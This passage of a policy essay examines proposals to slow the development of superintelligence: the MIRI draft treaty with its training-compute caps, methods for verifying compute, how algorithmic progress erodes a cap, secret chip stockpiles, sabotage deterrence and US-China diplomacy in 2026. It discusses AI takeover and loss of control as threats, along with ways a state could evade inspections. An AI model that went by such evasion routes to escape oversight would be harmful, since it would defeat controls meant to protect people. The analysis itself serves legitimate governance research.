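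Aviation shows that the worry is reasonable. Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's, which has helped make flying very safe. But the agency let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes of the plane.

A fixed wait or a cap on computing power avoids this problem, because an inspector can check compliance without judging whether a model is safe. But either rule slows harmless work as much as dangerous work. A country could impose the wait now and relax it as safety cases become more reliable.

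### The military and the lead over China

The EU's AI Act exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A similar exemption in a law on superintelligence would leave out one of the most likely places for it to be built. Secrecy makes ordinary inspection difficult, but evaluators can hold security clearances. Since 1988 the United States has had an independent board that reviews safety at its nuclear weapons plants, though it can only make recommendations. A limit on training could apply to every large data center, whoever the customer was.

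The remaining objection is that restraint at home would give China the lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If only they observed a 60-to-90-day wait, a loss of 3.5 to 5 months could use up between just under a third and more than four-fifths of that lead. The true loss might be smaller if, as Westover argues, much Chinese progress builds on American progress, since slowing American companies would then slow Chinese ones too. Amodei would protect the lead with controls on chip exports. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and concludes that this will probably require an agreement with China.

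## What an international agreement would require

The United States and China distrust each other, so an agreement between them to slow AI would have to let each check that the other is complying. One of the most detailed proposals comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence until people can build it safely, possibly for decades. The researchers admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign it.

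### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead a coalition and at first be the only members of its governing council. Other powerful countries might later gain seats, but the council would stay small so it could change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join the treaty itself. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. To encourage countries to join, the treaty would give members access to AI chips for permitted uses and deny nonmembers access.

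The treaty bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the practical rules cover earlier steps that inspectors can measure.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
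| Other training runs above 10²² operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods only |
| Smaller training runs | Allowed |
| Keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict enough that they would have made DeepSeek-R1 illegal, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and setting the cap too high could be fatal. People could still use existing models and develop specialized AI, such as the software in self-driving cars.

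The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. Anyone trying to break the cap sooner would need a larger cluster, which inspectors would be watching.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but think it is unavoidable, because better methods could make up for having less computation. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would look for violations by interviewing those people, encouraging whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.

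If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt its AI project, which seems to allow sabotage or military force. A procedure for settling disputes would make them less likely to do this by mistake.

Governments could adopt these measures in stages, starting by sharing information and building confidence, then adding restrictions as their concern grew. Arms control has usually developed this way.

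Scher and colleagues admit that under the treaty, people would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the AI industry and financial markets would suffer. Much of the equipment that AI companies are now buying would lose value if nobody could use it to train larger models.

The draft may also need tougher rules than it did a year ago. It puts few limits on how people use existing models, but Scher and colleagues warn that this would not be enough once a model could do much of AI research itself. Models at Google had not reached that point by October. Still, a treaty signed in 2027 might have to control how companies use their strongest models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections.

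### Why governments can check computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. Since TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, inspectors at a few sites could count most new chips before they reached a customer.

The chips then go into data centers that are hard to hide. A data center with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. Governments could compare the number of chips sold with the number in declared data centers, then search for any missing chips.

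Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check a declared training run without watching all of it. The developer regularly saves copies of the model and records the training done between them. Inspectors pick some of these intervals at random and repeat the training on computers that both sides trust. If the records for 5 percent of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

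| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centers are | What they compute, and small sites in ordinary buildings |
| Visits by inspectors | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | Sites that nobody has declared |
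| Monitoring devices on or in the chips | Whether the chips are training a model or running one | Tampering, and chips without the devices |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer's record is accurate | Training on hidden chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND were also hopeful that year, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but warned that some of the necessary devices did not exist yet or had not been rigorously tested. They recommended six largely independent layers of checks, some built into or attached to the chips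 and others relying on people. If the layers were fully independent and each had only a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 88 percent of violations.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Some plans would track only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon greatly outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

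China's own chip industry could make verification harder. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy while it built its own supply chain, which he thought was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China succeeds, inspectors will need access to its factories too. American export controls give China a reason to make its own chips, so they may slow Chinese AI now but make a later agreement harder to verify.

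### How better methods weaken a cap

A cap limits the number of operations, but researchers keep finding ways to get more from each one. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a fixed cap allows 9 times the effective computation after two years and 27 times after three. By then, the 16-chip cluster that needed two years to carry out a 10²⁴-operation training run could match that run's result in about four weeks.

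To keep the same protection, the treaty would have to cut the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to less than one. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies that range to a cap that never changes.

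| Time for the needed computation to halve | Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after three years | Time until the gain reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times | 7.8 years |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times | 2.8 years |

If a dangerous model needs 100 times as much computation as the cap allows, the cap would prevent one for about four years at the middle rate. But nobody knows how large the margin is, or whether there is one.

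Later work gives some reason to think a strict cap would last longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the past gain in efficiency appears only in large training runs, and that progress for small models has been far slower. The MIRI draft would allow only fairly small runs.

However, Ho's data stop in 2023, before AI wrote much of the code at AI companies, so progress may now be faster. It can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Threefold a year is still a sensible figure for planning, but a treaty could not rely on progress staying at that rate.

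If limits on research slowed progress in methods to a fifth of its usual pace, a 100-fold margin would last about 21 years instead of four. But such research is hard to monitor, and as Carlsmith points out, every chip outside the agreement becomes more dangerous as the methods improve. A cap on computation might therefore gain a few years, but a halt lasting decades would depend on research limits that nobody yet knows how to verify well.

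### Approving the next step without sharing secrets

During a complete halt, inspectors only have to check that nobody is training a large model. If an agreement lets development continue once it is safe enough, they also have to judge whether a particular model is safe, which may require knowing how its developer built it. Carlsmith thinks an international body would find it difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to judge safety without making countries share algorithms and other secrets.

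Suppose an American company asks to train a model by a new method that needs a tenth of the usual computation. Chinese inspectors could hardly judge the danger without studying the method, and China could then use it too. If the inspectors relied on an American report instead, they would have to trust a rival.

An agreement could limit inspectors to testing the finished model. This would protect more of the company's secrets, but the model would already exist, and its behavior in tests might not reliably predict its behavior in use. Countries could also form a joint international laboratory. All the members would then know the same secrets, but a single organization would control the most powerful AI.

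Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could monitor arms control agreements. An AI inspector could study a company's methods, report only whether they met the agreed standard, and then be erased, so that no foreign official learned the details. But both governments would have to trust the inspector with that decision, which would require solving part of the alignment problem first.

Carlsmith expects governments to find sharing the secrets especially hard to accept, unless company security is so poor that rivals can steal them anyway. In that case, the secrets may not be worth much. He also warns against leaving the problem until later, because if secret projects kept advancing during a halt, governments might soon need a way to approve careful work before one of those projects overtook it.

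### Secret projects and open breaches

A country could hide chips before inspections began. Reaching Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ operations in a year would take about 64,000 H100s running at half their top speed. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, which would be more than enough.

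Those chips had many different owners, and most probably served ordinary businesses. To use them for a secret project, a government would have to gather them in one place, supply about 90 megawatts of power and keep hundreds of skilled people quiet. Spies and satellites would have a fair chance of noticing, though many ordinary factories use as much electricity. Even a chance of discovery might deter a government if the penalty was severe.

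Inspections cannot stop a country from breaking the treaty openly. The draft lets countries keep their data centers, so one that withdrew could start a large training run almost immediately. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the world's AI chips and chip factories, which might give a decade or more of warning before anyone could rebuild them. They chose a more permissive treaty because it lets people keep using existing AI and seems easier for governments to accept, but it leaves much less time to respond to a breach.

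The biggest difficulty may be that the reasons for keeping the treaty could weaken over time. If intelligence agencies suspected a secret project, each government would have to decide whether to trust the treaty or restart its own work. The rivals would be in an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint only if it expects the others to show it too, so even a false suspicion could end the agreement.

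### Whether authoritarian states would gain

Whistleblowers and interviews are better at catching cheating in democracies, so a treaty that relied on them would favor dictatorships. An American engineer who discovers a secret project can talk to a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer who exposes a state secret is likely to go to prison.

Physical evidence is less biased in this way. A data center uses as much power in China as in the United States, and the draft explicitly supports each country's own intelligence gathering. A treaty should rely more on evidence from chips and power than on testimony, but this is hardest to do for research, where testimony matters most. China would also have doubts, since the United States runs secret military programs too.

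Carlsmith worries more broadly that restraint might give authoritarian governments an advantage that democracies should not concede. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty. That loss matters little if Tegmark is right that the winner of the race would lose control of its AI, but someone who expects researchers to solve alignment soon will think the treaty needlessly helps China.

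### Power and surveillance

The council would give two governments great power over what AI everyone else may build. Carlsmith counts this concentration of power among his main worries about international restraint, and thinks it would be worse if the same body also approved new models. Officials could also abuse their treaty powers at home, for example by using chip monitoring to spy on a competitor's business or using the research rules to silence a scientist who criticizes them.

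Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to dictatorship. They think that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reason to prefer the treaty to an unrestricted race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a milder treaty that gave officials less power.

One proposal is to keep the inspectors' powers narrow, put the inspectors under the control of several countries, and make their work public. The 16-chip limit is also a safeguard, because hardly any individuals own that much hardware. But if better methods forced the limit down to a single chip, inspections would extend from data centers to people's homes.

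The system might also remain in place after the danger has passed. The treaty could expire after a set period unless its members renewed it, but that would not guarantee that it ended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty could make renewal harder by requiring fresh evidence of danger and a vote in each national parliament, though the vote would be a weak check in countries without free elections.

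Scher and colleagues' conditions for ending the restrictions include years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods work. World leaders could also wait for solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. Each extra condition is defensible, but a long list would make it easier for officials who liked their new powers to argue that it was too early to end the restrictions.

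### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might restrain one another without signing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now of Meta, describe a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". No country would try to gain control of the world through AI, because each would know that its rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding. The rivals might start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks against power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centers.

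The advantage is that rivals don't have to trust each other and no parliament has to approve a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists to some extent, since large data centers are vulnerable and a great power has strong reasons not to let a rival dominate it.

A threat deters only if both sides know what will trigger it. The Soviet Union could see an American missile launch, but the start of an AI's rapid self-improvement might look like ordinary work in a data center. A government could wait for clear proof and act too late, or act on a guess and start a war over a harmless project. An attack on a data center also wouldn't eliminate copies of the model stored elsewhere or the researchers' knowledge.

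A treaty can include the threat of sabotage. The MIRI draft allows countries to disrupt a dangerous project if everything else fails, but it first provides agreed limits, inspections and a way to settle disputes. Without these, each government would decide for itself when to attack. Whether countries rely on a treaty or on the threat of sabotage alone, better information about rivals' data centers would make the arrangement safer.

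### Starting with democracies, or with China

Amodei's plan includes an agreement among companies in democracies, which could come before any deal with China. Democracies control most of the advanced chip supply chain, so they could limit China's progress while they slowed their own. They could also practice inspecting one another, since a mistake among allies would be less likely to cause a crisis. That practice would help solve the technical problems even if China never joined.

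Under an agreement without China, democracies could safely slow AI development only while their short lead lasted. China might also see the agreement as an attempt to hold it back and become less willing to negotiate. Democracies could reduce that danger by offering more chips to any country that accepted the same limits and inspections, but offering them before the inspections worked would give up their main source of leverage.

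An agreement that started with the United States and China would immediately cover most frontier development. Other countries would have time to join, since Scher and colleagues think they would need a couple of years to catch up. But these two governments also have the most to lose by stopping, and each would want the strongest proof that the other had stopped too. It might be sensible to develop inspections among allies while negotiating with China, without making either depend on the other.

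### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to slow down. On September 16, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify "will not address the problem", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). China said that month that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and it backed a UN-led framework, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework*. That falls far short of offering to stop training large models or to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers.

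Later in September, President Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI". The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but the countries would need to agree on definitions before they could ban anything.

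Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

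Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The promise is welcome, but it would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily see how much a commander relies on a machine. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to do the same.

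The United States and China kept competing throughout these talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in other countries. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

Less demanding agreements have attracted more support. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

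Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also wanted regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. Such pools could fit well with a treaty, since a few shared facilities would be easier to inspect than thousands of scattered chips, and poorer countries would get computing power in return for accepting limits.

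The next day Guterres told the UN Security Council that countries needed common methods "to evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. His term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The United States can veto any binding Security Council resolution, and Trump has already rejected global rules.

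The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods resemble the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, in which countries share information before they accept restrictions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Without limiting AI, they could make the channel more useful by agreeing which incidents each side must report and how quickly.
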